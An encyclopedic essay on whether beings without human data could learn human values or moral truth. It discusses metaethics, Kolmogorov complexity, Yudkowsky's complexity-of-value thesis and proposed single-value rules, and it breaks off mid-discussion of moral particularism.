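# Whether moral values can be learned without studying human moral judgements

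## The question and the terms it uses

People disagree about how anyone comes to know right from wrong. Some think human values form a long list that no short rule can summarize, so any other mind would have to learn the list from humans. Others think morality has a compact structure that a thinker could discover by reasoning, by feeling pleasure and pain, or by living with other agents. The dispute belongs mainly to ethics and to metaethics, which asks what moral claims are about and whether anything makes them true. Some writers on artificial intelligence have also taken it up, because the answer affects how much a machine would have to learn from people before it could act well.

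What could a visiting species know of right and wrong if it knew the laws of physics as well as anyone could, but had never met a human being and did not know what is on Earth? The thought experiment excludes facts about Earth because a species that knew the position of every atom here would already have every library and every conversation among its data.

### What the visitors may look at

A moral judgement is a verdict that something is right, wrong, good or bad, whether it is spoken, written or only held in mind. The least strict way to keep such verdicts from the visitors is to let them watch people but never learn what anyone approves or condemns. They see parents feed their children and drivers brake for pedestrians, and they may even scan brains.

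Excluding human moral judgements from the data is harder than it sounds. A crowd can express a moral judgement without words by shunning a thief, and a good enough brain scan might detect one that a person never expresses. Whoever removed the moral parts would already need to know which parts are moral, and philosophers have no agreed test for this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) calls it "strikingly hard" to say exactly which claims count as moral ones.

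A stricter rule leaves out human beings altogether. The visitors can still learn from the rest of the world, including other animals, their own history, and their own pleasures and pains. They might try the imaginary game described in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, a post from February 2026. In the game, very different intelligent beings all aim to give the same answer to a moral question, relying only on what all of them know, such as the pressures that shape any civilization that survives and grows. The visitors could play without knowing that human beings exist.

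Under the strictest rule they have reasoning alone, and may not draw even on their own experience.

Writers on AI sometimes use a different restriction. Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an entry on a reference site about making AI systems safe and beneficial, discusses an AI that must do right "without further looking at humans". This AI gets no more advice from people once it is finished, but its makers may have studied humans for as long as they liked before then.

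### Human values, moral truth, and caring about either

The visitors might be trying to find out what humans actually value, which is a question about one species, like what humans eat. Or they might be looking for moral truth, if there is any. Answering one question doesn't necessarily answer the other, since humans may value things that are wrong.

*Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?*, a post about which goals to give advanced AI, similarly separates the question of whether there is a real truth about morality from the question of which moral values people would accept after hearing many arguments and revising their views. It treats the first question as intractable and "practically inert", and recommends working on the second, which psychology could in principle settle. People who disagree about moral truth could still agree on which values humans would reach through reflection.

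That may be good advice for human beings trying to get along, but it does not help the visitors. Which arguments people would accept depends on what people are like, so visitors with no human data cannot begin to work it out, whereas moral truth might be open to anyone who can think.

Knowing what is right also differs from caring about it. Suppose the visitors conclude that torture is wrong. Motivational internalists hold that anyone who sincerely makes such a judgement feels at least some pull to act on it. Externalists reply that someone might sincerely make it and remain unmoved because they are depressed, weak-willed or evil. The test case is the "amoralist", whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* describes as an apparently rational, strong-willed person who seems to make moral judgements but is utterly indifferent to them.

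Some psychologists think that psychopathic people come close to knowing moral standards without caring about them. *Rational, emotional, or both?*, a 2021 paper on psychopathy and moral decisions, discusses the suggestion that they can tell right from wrong but lack the motivation to act accordingly. Other researchers dispute this. *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024) describes an experiment with American online workers who varied in psychopathy. The experimenters asked some of them whether they personally found an action acceptable, and others whether society would. The answers seemed to reflect differences both in how participants understood society's standards and in their personal standards. So psychopathy is not a clear example of full moral knowledge without concern.

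The internalist's claim about moral judgement matters only for learning moral truth. Whether or not the internalist is right, visitors could learn every human value without wanting to act on any of them, just as an anthropologist can describe a custom perfectly without wanting to follow it.

The table gives a plausible answer for each combination, with the condition on which it rests.

| What the visitors may use | Could they learn what people value? | Could they learn moral truth, if there is any? | Would they care? |
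|---|---|---|---|
| Human behaviour, but no verdicts | A good deal, though behaviour mixes what people want with their mistakes | Yes, if moral facts are facts about human welfare and the visitors can tell that they are | Not from watching alone |
| The world and other creatures, but no people | Only what people share with other creatures | Yes, if moral facts concern suffering or cooperation wherever they occur | Perhaps, if they already have sympathy that reaches strangers |
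| Reasoning alone | Hardly anything | Yes, if morality is like mathematics or follows from rational agency | Yes, if being rational includes being moved by moral reasons |

### Terminal and instrumental values

A terminal value is something a person values for its own sake, and an instrumental value is something a person values because it helps bring about something else they value. In Yudkowsky's *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, a person who wants chocolate takes the car keys in order to drive to the supermarket. When the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there, the person no longer has a reason to take the keys or make the drive.

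Questions about why something is good tend to follow such a chain. Helping people in need is good because it is good that their needs are met, and that is good perhaps because it pleases them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) uses this example to show that the chain must end at something whose goodness does not come from the goodness of anything else. Physics would help the visitors with most of the chain, which is largely a matter of what causes what, but it would not obviously help them with the end.

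Philosophers have given very different accounts of what is good in itself. Hedonists accept only pleasure and the absence of pain. William Frankena's 1973 list has dozens of entries, including knowledge, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation.

Such lists usually cover intrinsic value, meaning what *is* good for its own sake, whereas a terminal value is what somebody *treats* as good for its own sake. What is good for a person may also not be good overall. Health benefits a villain, for example, but one may still deny that it is a good thing for the villain to be healthy. Visitors who had worked out what benefits each human being would therefore not yet know which benefits ought to exist.

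### Kolmogorov complexity

Whether the end of the chain is one item or a long list is partly a question about the length of descriptions, and mathematics has a measure for that. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Take these two strings of forty digits:

`0101010101010101010101010101010101010101`

`0110100011101011000010111001010111100010`

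A program for the patterned string only needs the instruction to print "01" twenty times. The irregular one seems to need a program that contains all forty digits. The saving is trivial for strings this short, but at a million digits the patterned string needs only "print 01 five hundred thousand times", which is hardly longer than before, while the irregular one needs a program of about a million digits. A string is compressible if it has a description much shorter than itself, and most strings are not.

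Conditional complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints a string when the program is given some other information. Mathematicians write the complexity of *w* given *x* as K(*w* | *x*). For example, let *x* be an irregular string of a million 0s and 1s, and let *w* be the same string with the 0s and 1s swapped. A program that prints *w* without *x* must be about a million digits long, but a program that is given *x* can be very short because it only has to swap the digits.

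The same may be true of human values. The complexity of value thesis is the claim that they have no short description, but a description that is long on its own might be short for someone who already has a record of human behaviour, and somewhat longer for someone who has only facts about other animals. What the visitors are allowed to study therefore changes how much they have to learn, as well as how hard it is to learn. A short program can also be useless in practice. Arbital acknowledges that a small program might pick out something like human values by re-running whole evolutionary histories until a species like ours appeared, but this would take an absurd amount of computing.

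The measure depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. If *L* and *M* are two general-purpose languages, then

K<sub>*M*</sub>(*w*) ≤ K<sub>*L*</sub>(*w*) + *c*,

where *c* is roughly the length of a program, written in *M*, that runs programs written in *L*. This constant is the same for every string *w*, so for long strings it usually makes little difference. It can make a great deal of difference to a single string that someone has in mind beforehand. A language with a built-in command "print human values" would give human values a complexity of almost nothing, because the whole description would sit inside the language. Claims that values are simple or complex mean something only for a language that nobody has stocked with values in advance. English, with its ready-made word "good", is a poor guide.

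No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string, and in any fixed, sound system of mathematics there is a limit above which no one can prove that a particular string's complexity lies. These facts put the two sides of the dispute in unequal positions. Someone who thinks morality is compact could settle the matter by producing the short rule and showing that it works, while someone who disagrees can only show that the rules proposed so far fail and give reasons to expect the next one to fail.

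### What the main views of morality predict

Moral realists, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's broad sense of the term, hold that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of them are true. Many add that these facts do not depend on what anyone thinks or feels about them. If this stronger view is right, the visitors have something to discover, and if they contradict us about torture, one side is mistaken. It does not follow that they will succeed, because they would still need some moral premise to start from. As David Hume argued, no "ought" follows from an "is" alone.

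Other philosophers think moral truth depends on attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) takes Sharon Street as a leading example. For Street, what an agent has reason to do depends on the values that agent happens to start with. She accepts that a perfectly coherent Caligula, who values other people's suffering above all, would have reason to torture them. On this view, the visitors could work out a morality by reflection, but it would match ours only as far as their starting attitudes did. To learn ours, they would need facts about human attitudes.

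Kantians hold that morality follows from being a rational agent. Christine Korsgaard argues that it is incoherent to value anything without also valuing the capacity for rational choice, in other people as well as in oneself. If she is right, the visitors could work out the core of morality by reasoning alone, though perhaps not all of it, and any who ignored it would be failing as rational agents. Onora O'Neill, another Kantian, derives prohibitions on harming, coercing and deceiving others from the need for principles that everyone could share, but she thinks many other moral questions need further argument.

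Some philosophers deny that any moral claim is true. On their view, the visitors can only learn what people value or decide what to value themselves.

Wei Dai's *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* sorts the possibilities by what most intelligent beings would end up valuing, and some of its cases fall between the standard views. In one, most minds have a part that discovers moral facts and is motivated by them, but that part does not fully control what they do. The visitors would then share some values with us and keep others of their own. In another, there are no facts about what everyone should value, but there are facts about the right way to turn a jumble of emotions and drives into settled preferences. The visitors could learn that method without studying us, but they would still need to know about our emotions and drives to work out our values. Dai also considers that reflection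 might never settle, and that drinking a cup of coffee beforehand could change where a person ends up. There would then be no single set of considered human values to learn.

In *Constructing the World* (2012), David Chalmers considers a case similar to that of the visitors. He asks what an ideal reasoner could work out from all the physical truths, all the truths about what experiences are like, the reasoner's own place in the world, and a statement that nothing has been left out. He concludes that on any plausible metaethical view, the reasoner could work out every moral truth there is. For example, if morality is relative to a society's standards, the reasoner can infer those standards from the social facts. If moral knowledge requires the right emotions, the ideal reasoner will have them.

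Hunt (2020), in *Unscrutable Morality*, makes two objections to Chalmers's argument that moral truths follow from *non-moral* truths. The first is that Chalmers assumes too much, because these non-moral truths include truths about meanings, intentions and social roles, which the reasoner would first have to derive from physics and experience. The second concerns emotions. Suppose a humane observer could live through the experiences of Vlad the Impaler, who in Hunt's story repents and then relapses. An observer who felt only what Vlad felt would lack the humane response to the killing, while one who kept that response would have nothing to repent of and would miss whatever repentance teaches. Hunt concludes that if we learn moral truths through emotion, no individual could know them all.

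This objection is narrower than it may seem, because someone who cannot know *every* moral truth may still know that impaling people is wrong. Chalmers's reasoner can draw on the inner life of every human being, which the visitors cannot do. Even if Chalmers is right, his result doesn't show whether the visitors could learn moral truths from less information.

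## Whether terminal values are incompressible

People who think other minds would have to learn values from human beings often rely on an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety. He developed it in essays from the late 2000s and in Arbital's entry on complexity of value, which he edited with others. The argument's supporters accept that short rules can summarize much of what people do. In an example from an older wiki page, the desire to survive explains many smaller goals and actions. The dispute is over whether terminal values, the ends that explain everything else, can also be summarized briefly.

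### Complexity, incompressibility and fragility

The thesis combines three claims that could be true or false separately.

Intrinsic complexity is the claim that a full specification of what people value would contain many independent facts that no simple rule generates. Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary conversation in which someone tries to explain to an AI which kinds of happiness are worthwhile. The AI proposes a universe full of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After more explanation, it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, then a person living in a simulation. The human objects that relationships should be with real people, so the AI asks what makes a relationship good. Each answer adds something the AI could not have worked out from the earlier ones.

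Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, adds that a list of values would not be enough, because people also weigh values against each other. A shopper with 24 criteria would need a weight for each, and if the criteria interact, there are also 276 pairs to consider. But many of Heylighen's criteria are instrumental, so the length of the list is weak evidence that people have many terminal values. Shoppers care about price because of what else the money could buy, and about reliability because breakdowns disrupt other plans.

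Incompressibility is the claim that attempts to reduce the facts about human values to an elegant principle fail, and that no simple instruction would happen to produce very good outcomes either. The first part adds little to intrinsic complexity, since facts that no simple rule generates have no short description. The second adds more, because a device can produce a good result without containing any description of what makes it good. A thermostat, for example, keeps people comfortable by responding only to temperature. Someone who accepts that human values are complex could still hope for a simple instruction that works this way.

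Fragility is the claim that leaving out a small part of the specification can destroy most of the value. Suppose a complete description of worthwhile happiness takes 1,000 bytes. According to Arbital, an AI that works from 950 of them might achieve none of the value instead of 95% of it, perhaps because the missing bytes specified that someone must be conscious of the happiness. The older wiki page compares this to dialing a phone number, where getting nine of ten digits right does not reach someone 90% similar to the friend being called. The comparison also shows that fragility does not depend on complexity, because a phone number is very short.

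In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky (2009) imagines minds that have almost all human values but lack one. A mind that never gets bored finds its single best experience and replays it forever. A mind that wants only feelings enjoys the sense of having made a discovery or helped a friend, without doing either. A third makes real discoveries but is not conscious, so it cannot enjoy them, though Yudkowsky says he does not know whether such a mind is possible. In another essay, *In Praise of Boredom*, he names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the things whose loss would matter most.

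Some readers of Yudkowsky's 2009 essay did not share his reactions. One doubted that endless repetition of the best experience would be so bad. Another compared values to the beams that hold up a tower. Removing one of only four beams is disastrous, but this mainly shows how important each beam is. A tower with 25 smaller beams might survive the loss of one. Yudkowsky anticipated the objection that any successful mind would get bored, since trying new things is useful. He replied that most goal-seeking agents would explore only as long as exploring paid off, then repeat the best option they had found. Humans want novelty even after that point.

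Fragility matters more for agents that act than for those that only want to understand what people value. If the visitors correctly described 95% of what people value, they would know a great deal about us. The missing 5% would be disastrous only if they used great power to remake the world to match their description.

### From a list of values to the need for human data

The argument for learning from people has four steps:

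1. People value many things for their own sake.
2. These things do not reduce to one another.
3. So no short rule yields all of them.
4. So an agent without human values can only get them from people.

The dozens of entries in Frankena's list support the first step. But Frankena wrote the list in fewer than a hundred English words, so its length does not show that human values are complex in the mathematical sense. The complexity would have to lie in what the words mean. Arbital also makes this point, arguing that many of the terms seem to have no simple definition that separates the valuable forms of a thing from the worthless ones. Some moral philosophers make a similar claim about moral terms, which they call "shapeless".

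For the second step, Arbital suggests a way to test the claim that people want *A* only because it leads to *B*. The test is to look for a better way to get *B*. A little more freedom can make a person a little happier, so an agent that wanted only happiness might sometimes promote freedom. A much more powerful agent could produce more happiness by building an enormous number of brains and setting each of them to maximum happiness, with no freedom at all. Anyone who thinks this outcome leaves something out must value something besides happiness.

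The test depends on a human reaction at the end. A convinced hedonist can look at the happy brains and say that nothing is missing. If most people disagree, that is good evidence that people value more than happiness, but it does not show that they are right to do so.

The third step does not follow from the second. No even number is a means to another even number, yet the rule "start at 2 and keep adding 2" generates them all. Similarly, friendship, adventure and justice could each be an end in itself while a short description picked out all three. The description might be "the things an intelligent social animal tends to want after evolving in certain conditions". It would not have to mention anything people want more than friendship. The test for better means shows that people are motivated by many ends, but not that those ends lack a short description.

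Arbital also argues for the third step by contrasting values with factual reasoning, which it describes as having a simple core. A good reasoner prefers simpler hypotheses and shifts its confidence towards those that fit the evidence. Natural selection favoured ancestors who could find fruit trees and identify poisonous snakes, and this gave humans enough of that core to discover general relativity, a problem no hunter-gatherer ever faced. If values have no comparable core, an agent could learn to act well in many moral situations and still go badly wrong in a new one. How far moral training carries over to new situations is partly an empirical question.

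The contrast between factual reasoning and morality is less sharp than it looks, because the simple core of factual reasoning is a method and contains no facts. A reasoner still has to look at snakes to learn which ones are poisonous. Morality could likewise have a short method that needs a great deal of data about what helps and harms particular creatures. A better reason to treat the two differently is that a reasoner with false beliefs about snakes will sooner or later make a prediction that fails, but an agent that cares only about paperclips may predict everything correctly. Nothing it observes will then push it towards caring about anything else.

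The fourth step is open to two objections. First, people might not be the only source, since other social animals may share some of our values. Second, as the older wiki page acknowledges, some human values may have nothing to do with morality, and the ones that do may form a smaller and more manageable set. Frankena's list includes adventure, power and the enjoyment of art, and a person could care about none of these without being immoral. So even if there is no short rule for everything people want, there might be one for how they ought to treat each other.

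### What counting can prove

Most strings are not compressible, and Arbital gives this as a mathematical reason to expect that every short rule for human values will fail. The proof works by counting. There are eight strings of three binary digits but only seven shorter strings, including the empty one, that could serve as programs. Each program prints at most one string, so at least one of the eight has no shorter program.

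For longer strings the shortage of short programs gets much worse. There are 2<sup>*n*</sup> strings of *n* bits, but fewer than 2<sup>*n*−*k*+1</sup> programs that are at least *k* bits shorter. The share of strings that a program can shorten by *k* bits or more is therefore less than

2<sup>*n*−*k*+1</sup> / 2<sup>*n*</sup> = 1 / 2<sup>*k*−1</sup>.

According to Arbital, fewer than 1 in 1,024 strings of 1,000 bytes can be compressed to 990 bytes. This is true, but the fraction is far smaller. Such compression saves 80 bits, so it is possible for fewer than 1 string in 2<sup>79</sup>, or about 1 in 600 billion trillion. Arbital's figure is roughly the right limit for a saving of ten bits rather than ten bytes, since 1,024 is 2<sup>10</sup>. Fewer than 1 string in 2<sup>7919</sup> can be compressed to ten bytes.

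These limits hold in every programming language because they depend only on how many programs there are. Changing the language can change which strings have short programs, but most strings will still not have one.

The counting argument shows that short descriptions are rare among all possible strings. It would be very strong if human values had been picked at random from those strings, but they weren't. The argument doesn't tell us whether a string produced by an orderly process has a short description. The first million digits of π look random, but a short program prints them. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) notes that Newton's law of gravity is a short piece of code that greatly compresses observations of falling objects. Before Newton, someone could have used the same counting argument to argue that no such law was likely to exist.

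Evolution and culture produced human values, and both have regularities. Heylighen describes many instincts as stand-ins for natural selection, because they stop harmful behaviour before it kills the animal. A dislike of bitterness, for example, makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry. If many of our values began this way, a theory of what helped our ancestors survive and reproduce should predict many of them.

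But values can share an origin without sharing a goal. According to the older wiki page, natural selection leaves behind separate drives, which keep operating whether or not they still serve their original purpose. People enjoy sweet food, for example, without thinking of it as protection against famine. A theory of human values would have to specify which drives evolution happened to produce, and that depends on what our ancestors ate, what hunted them, how they lived together, and possibly a good deal of luck. Human values also depend on accidents of culture. Nobody has measured how much of human value such a theory could predict.

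Human values are therefore very unlikely to be incompressible in the strict sense of having no regularities at all. But Yudkowsky's argument does not require this. Values could be enormously compressible and still have to be learned, just as a newcomer to a library condensed into one book would still have to read the book.

How surprising a short rule would be also depends on what morality is. Arbital acknowledges that nobody can firmly establish the thesis without a metaethics clear enough to rule out any prior reason for values to be simple. A philosopher commenting on Wei Dai's *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* argues that if value depends on what humans are like, it can inherit all the complexity of human beings. But if value is a basic feature of reality, the philosopher adds, the usual preference for simple theories gives some reason to expect it to be simple. Someone who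 already accepts moral realism may therefore reasonably give the counting argument less weight.

### Short programs, long computations

One reply to Yudkowsky appeals to a small program that re-runs evolution until a species like ours appears. Arbital's example is a Turing machine, an idealized computer that follows a fixed table of rules, with only a hundred states. It discards a hundred billion intelligent species before finding one like ours. If the machine uses two symbols, its table has 200 entries of about nine bits each, for a total of about 1,800 bits, or 225 bytes. If some such machine worked, human values would have a very low Kolmogorov complexity, however complicated they seem to us.

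Besides the computing required, Arbital objects that creating and discarding all those thinking beings would be a moral horror. Ruling out such machines changes the thesis, which in Arbital's final version is about specifications that people could find and use by acceptable means. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time and moral harm, so a proof that it is low would not refute this version.

The visitors would also have to tell the machine which species to stop at. Picking out one species from a hundred billion takes only about 37 bits, less than five typed letters take up. But visitors who know nothing about human beings couldn't tell which 37 bits to use. They could run the machine and get a hundred billion moralities without knowing which was ours.

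The human genome gives another upper limit on the information in inherited values, given the laws of physics and the cell that reads the genes. It has about 3.1 billion base pairs, and each can be one of four kinds, which takes two bits to record. The total is 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes. The true figure for values is surely much smaller, since the genome also has to build the rest of the body, and a lot of it is repetitive.

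The limit is too loose to decide much, because it allows the inherited part of human values to take up anywhere from a few hundred bytes to hundreds of megabytes. It also leaves out what people learn from those around them. Genes may give people a concern for their reputation, but a duellist and a monk have very different ideas about what a good reputation requires. And since a human genome is itself human data, visitors who had one would already know something about us, even without watching how we live.

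A more promising reply uses conditional complexity. Let *w* be a description of human values and *x* a detailed record of human lives. Apart from a relatively small correction,

K(*w*) ≤ K(*x*) + K(*w* | *x*).

If K(*w* | *x*) is tiny, nearly all the information in human values is already in the record. A one-sentence instruction such as "find out what these people would want if they knew more and had thought longer" might be enough to recover those values, if it were made precise and the record were the right one.

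Yudkowsky accepts this possibility. Arbital's thesis is that there is no simple "non-meta" solution, and he explains in the discussion under the entry that a meta solution adds a level of indirection. An example would be an AI that asks people what they mean whenever their wishes are unclear. But according to Arbital, nobody yet knows a simple rule that would take in observations of humans and output their true values, and inferring values from behaviour raises problems of its own. A low conditional complexity does not help the visitors, because following the instruction requires observing people and they have none to observe.

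### Proposals for a single value

The most direct answer to Yudkowsky would be a short rule that works, and several people have proposed one.

Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, proposed that only pleasure and the absence of pain are valuable in themselves. The standard counterexample is a world full of brains set to maximum happiness, but a convinced hedonist could accept that world. Bentham's rule is also longer than it looks, because a program that maximizes pleasure has to recognize pleasure. The first suggestion in Arbital's imaginary conversation, a universe of tiny programs receiving rewards, is an example of how a program could get this wrong.

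Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed progress in compressing information. In his 2008 paper, something is beautiful to an observer to the extent that the observer can describe it briefly, given what the observer already knows. It is interesting for as long as the observer is still finding shorter descriptions. He writes this as

*I*(*D*, *O*(*t*)) ∼ ∂*B*(*D*, *O*(*t*)) / ∂*t*,

where *B* is the beauty of the data *D* to the observer *O* at time *t*, and *I* is how interesting the data are. A dark room is boring because there is nothing left to learn about it, and so is a screen of random static, because nobody will ever find a pattern in it. In between are science, music and jokes, which all let people discover patterns that they had missed. An agent with this drive gets a reward for every bit it saves.

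In *AI Alignment*, a talk published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky recalls hearing Schmidhuber present compression progress as the only goal an AI would need. He replied that the best way to achieve it would be to build a machine that encrypts simple streams of digits and later reveals the key. Suppose the machine encrypts a million 1s. Until it reveals the key, the result looks random, and an observer needs about a million bits to store it. Afterwards, the observer can store it as "a million 1s, encrypted with this key", which saves almost a million bits. The machine can then repeat this with a new key. No scientist could produce compression progress as quickly, but nobody would think the machine's work worthwhile.

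A defender could change the measure to count only new *methods* of compression, so that the trick would work once and the agent would then have to look for something else. This might be a better account of curiosity, but it would not explain why people also want health or justice. Schmidhuber's claim is narrower than the goal Yudkowsky describes. He sets aside rewards that come from outside the brain, such as the pleasure of a hot bath on a cold day, and presents curiosity as a useful addition to an agent's other goals. The encryption machine is a strong objection to making compression progress the only value, but a much weaker objection to Schmidhuber's account of why people find things interesting.

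In *Universal Ethics*, Vidal and Delahaye propose a value that any intelligent being could adopt, including extraterrestrials. They call it organized complexity and measure it by logical depth, which is the time an object's shortest program takes to produce it. A row of zeros is shallow because its short program finishes quickly. A random string is also shallow because its program, though long, only copies out the digits. The first million digits of π are deep because their short program must run for a long time. Vidal and Delahaye think living things, symphonies and scientific theories are deep in the same way, and they say we should preserve such things, create more of them and promote whatever creates them.

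Vidal and Delahaye cite Bitcoin as a good example, because the computing work in its public record makes the record almost impossible to forge. Zenil (2018), in *A Review and Introduction to New Aspects of Digital and Computational Approaches*, uses Bitcoin as a counterexample, arguing that mining it adds to the logical depth of the world without any evident benefit, while using up electricity and natural resources. Vidal and Delahaye could answer that generating the electricity destroys more organized complexity, in forests and oceans, than the mining creates. This would be hard to check, because no program can calculate logical depth in general. Under Vidal and Delahaye's rule, filling warehouses with the digits of π also seems to count as good.

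Their proposal comes closer than the others to something the visitors could use, since its definition never mentions human beings. But Vidal and Delahaye used human data to arrive at it. They say a universal ethics should justify values almost all societies share, such as health, friendship and honesty. They reject energy flow as a measure partly because it would give paintings and sculptures no value, and reject Kolmogorov complexity because it is highest for random strings. At each point they compared a formula with things people already care about. The visitors could write down the same formulas but would have no such examples to help them choose.

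Simple values would reduce the problem of specifying values safely, but might not remove it. A commenter on Arbital's entry supposes that all humans are certain that they want nothing except as much diamond as possible. The commenter thinks we would still not be ready to commit irrevocably to one written definition of that goal.

### Complex values and simple outcomes

A simple instruction might lead to very good outcomes even if it left out most of what people value. To suggest how, Wei Dai imagines an alien who has all the values of a typical human and one more, a desire to fill the universe with matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. The alien cares about this far more than anything else. As long as he cannot do it, he lives much like any human. If he hands his values on to a superintelligent machine, the universe becomes extremely simple, although his values are slightly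 more complex than ours.

Dai thinks humans might resemble the alien more than they realize. Many of our desires are easy to satisfy. A person wants enough food and some close friends, but not vast amounts of either. If only a few human values keep growing in importance as resources increase, those few would largely decide what a very rich civilization did. A machine with only those values could then give us almost everything we want. Dai is unsure whether human values are like this.

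The suggestion assumes that values add up. Suppose nineteen values are worth at most one point each, and a twentieth is worth one point for every star a civilization uses. With a billion stars, an agent that pursued only the twentieth value would get a billion points out of a possible billion and nineteen, so leaving out the others would hardly matter. But if the values multiply, a zero in any one makes the total zero. Dai points out that values that interact in this way would have to stay in the specification.

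In Yudkowsky's examples of fragility, values multiply, so losing one can make the whole worthless. On his view, a universe full of discoveries is worth nothing if nobody is conscious of them. People probably add some values and multiply others. A dull week does not ruin a good year, but few people would want a long and healthy life without ever being conscious. Finding out which values add and which multiply would require studying human preferences in detail. A short list of the values that matter most could therefore be the result of learning from people, even if it could not replace that learning.

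### Predicting some values from others

In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) rejects the claim that human values are irreducibly complex. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin does not want a scorpion in the bedroom. The cousin may never have thought about scorpions, but we can predict the preference because a scorpion threatens other things the cousin surely values, such as good health.

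De Font-Reaulx uses the word "value" for anything a person would judge good or bad on encountering it, so his values include instrumental ones. He proposes that the value of an outcome *o* to a person is

V(*o*) = r(*o*) + Σ<sub>*i*</sub> Impact(*o*, *x*<sub>*i*</sub>).

Here r(*o*) is how much the person values *o* for its own sake, and the sum covers the other outcomes *x*<sub>*i*</sub> that *o* makes more or less likely. In a simple version of the theory, the impact on one of these outcomes works out as

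Impact(*o*, *x*) = [V(*x*) − V(not *x*)] × [P(*x* | *o*) − P(*x* | not *o*)],

which is how much the person cares about *x*, multiplied by how much *o* changes its probability. The probabilities are the person's own estimates.

To put invented numbers on the scorpion example, suppose the cousin rates a sting at −50 and no sting at 0, and thinks that a scorpion in the bedroom would raise the chance of a sting from 0 to 20%. The impact is −50 × 0.2 = −10. If the cousin has no feelings about scorpions for their own sake, r is 0 and the total value is −10. Anyone who knows how the cousin feels about stings and what the cousin believes about scorpions can calculate this total.

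The same method applies to things that nobody has experienced. People have never shown by their behaviour what they think of some new kind of global catastrophe, but their attitude is easy to predict because the catastrophe would destroy so much else they care about. This helps anyone who has to learn human values from limited evidence. It also weakens arguments that rely on how varied human wants appear to be. De Font-Reaulx's examples of apparent disorder include fast cars, burgers, national holidays and goals for Liverpool, but many such wants may serve a smaller number of ends.

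But Yudkowsky and his supporters already accept that instrumental values follow from terminal ones together with facts about the world. Their thesis is about r, which de Font-Reaulx's formula takes as given. De Font-Reaulx quotes Hume's example of a man who exercises to stay healthy and wants to be healthy because sickness is painful, but who can give no further reason for hating pain. The formula describes the chain of reasons that ends in the hatred of pain, but it doesn't identify what other chains might end in.

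De Font-Reaulx thinks that humans have a capacity to evaluate experiences as positive or negative, and that it supplies the basic values from which the brain calculates the others. If this capacity followed a simple rule, terminal values would be compact. He mentions pleasure and pain as a candidate for that rule but says the evidence has made it implausible, and he offers no other short rule. So his theory may greatly shorten the description of humans' instrumental values without shortening the description of their terminal values.

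The terminal part also decides some of the hardest cases. Suppose someone could exchange a real friend for a perfect simulation without changing anything they experienced afterwards. Having the real friend would then have zero impact on every later experience, so whether the person should want the real friend would depend entirely on r.

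## Whether moral terms follow a pattern an outsider could find

Philosophers have long argued over whether words such as "wrong" and "cruel" follow any rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), moral generalists think principles are the key to understanding morality. Moral particularists deny this and think that whether an action is right depends on the details of the situation, in ways that no set of principles captures.

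The visitors could use a principle only if they could tell when it applied. "Just actions are permissible" wouldn't help someone who can't recognize justice. They would need principles that lead from non-moral facts, such as who got hurt and what people intended, to a moral verdict. "Do whatever produces the most happiness" is a very short principle of this kind. For the visitors, then, the dispute is about whether morality has a short description in non-moral terms.

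### Reasons that change sides

Suppose someone borrows a book from a friend and then learns that the friend stole it from a library. Having borrowed a book is normally a reason to return it to the lender, but here it arguably gives no reason, not even a weak one that the library's claim outweighs. Particularists conclude that the same fact can count for an action in one situation, against it in another, and not at all in a third, a view called holism about reasons.

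Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* that reasons of every kind can change with context. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue. Similarly, the fact that an action is illegal usually counts against it, but may count in its favour if the point is to protest against the law.

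Generalists can reply by building the exceptions into the reason. A promise may give no reason to act if the promised act is immoral, or if someone extracted the promise by threats. The full reason would then be "I promised to do it, nobody forced me to promise, and it isn't immoral". Dancy objects that only the promise counts in favour of acting, while the absence of threats merely allows it to count. This distinction hardly matters to the visitors, because a complete list of conditions would let them predict the verdict whichever conditions were called reasons. They would have difficulty only if the list never ended or had to include words like "immoral".

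Another reply, from the philosopher Roger Crisp, is that virtues always count in favour of an action and vices always count against it. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, lying may be unobjectionable in a game of bluff, but Crisp would say that dishonesty always counts against an action. Dancy doubts that virtues always count in favour. He says it may be considerate to wipe a torturer's brow, but that is hardly a reason to do it. Even if Crisp is right, this helps the visitors little, because they would still have to work out which lies are dishonest.

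Morality could have a short description even if holism is true. A hall light with a switch at each end might be on whenever the two switches are in different positions. Pushing one switch up turns the light on if the other is down, and off if the other is up. Pushing a switch up therefore has no constant effect, but one sentence describes every case. Dancy thinks that if reasons are holistic, any moral principle that happened to hold would be a "cosmic accident". Generalists answer that the principle could have an explanation. For example, if being good simply were being pleasant without malice, that would explain why malicious pleasure doesn't count as good.

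### Learning "cruel" from examples

In 1981 John McDowell raised a more serious difficulty for outsiders. He suggested that someone might have a very long list of the things a moral term applies to and still find no way to group them without using the term itself. An outsider in this position could not apply the term to new cases. Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* traces the idea that moral terms are "shapeless" to McDowell's suggestion.

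McDowell argued against the view that a word such as "cruel" can be split into a description and an attitude. Croom's *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations* outlines this view, on which people could master the description without sharing the attitude. They could then pick out cruel acts as easily as we do without disapproving of any of them.

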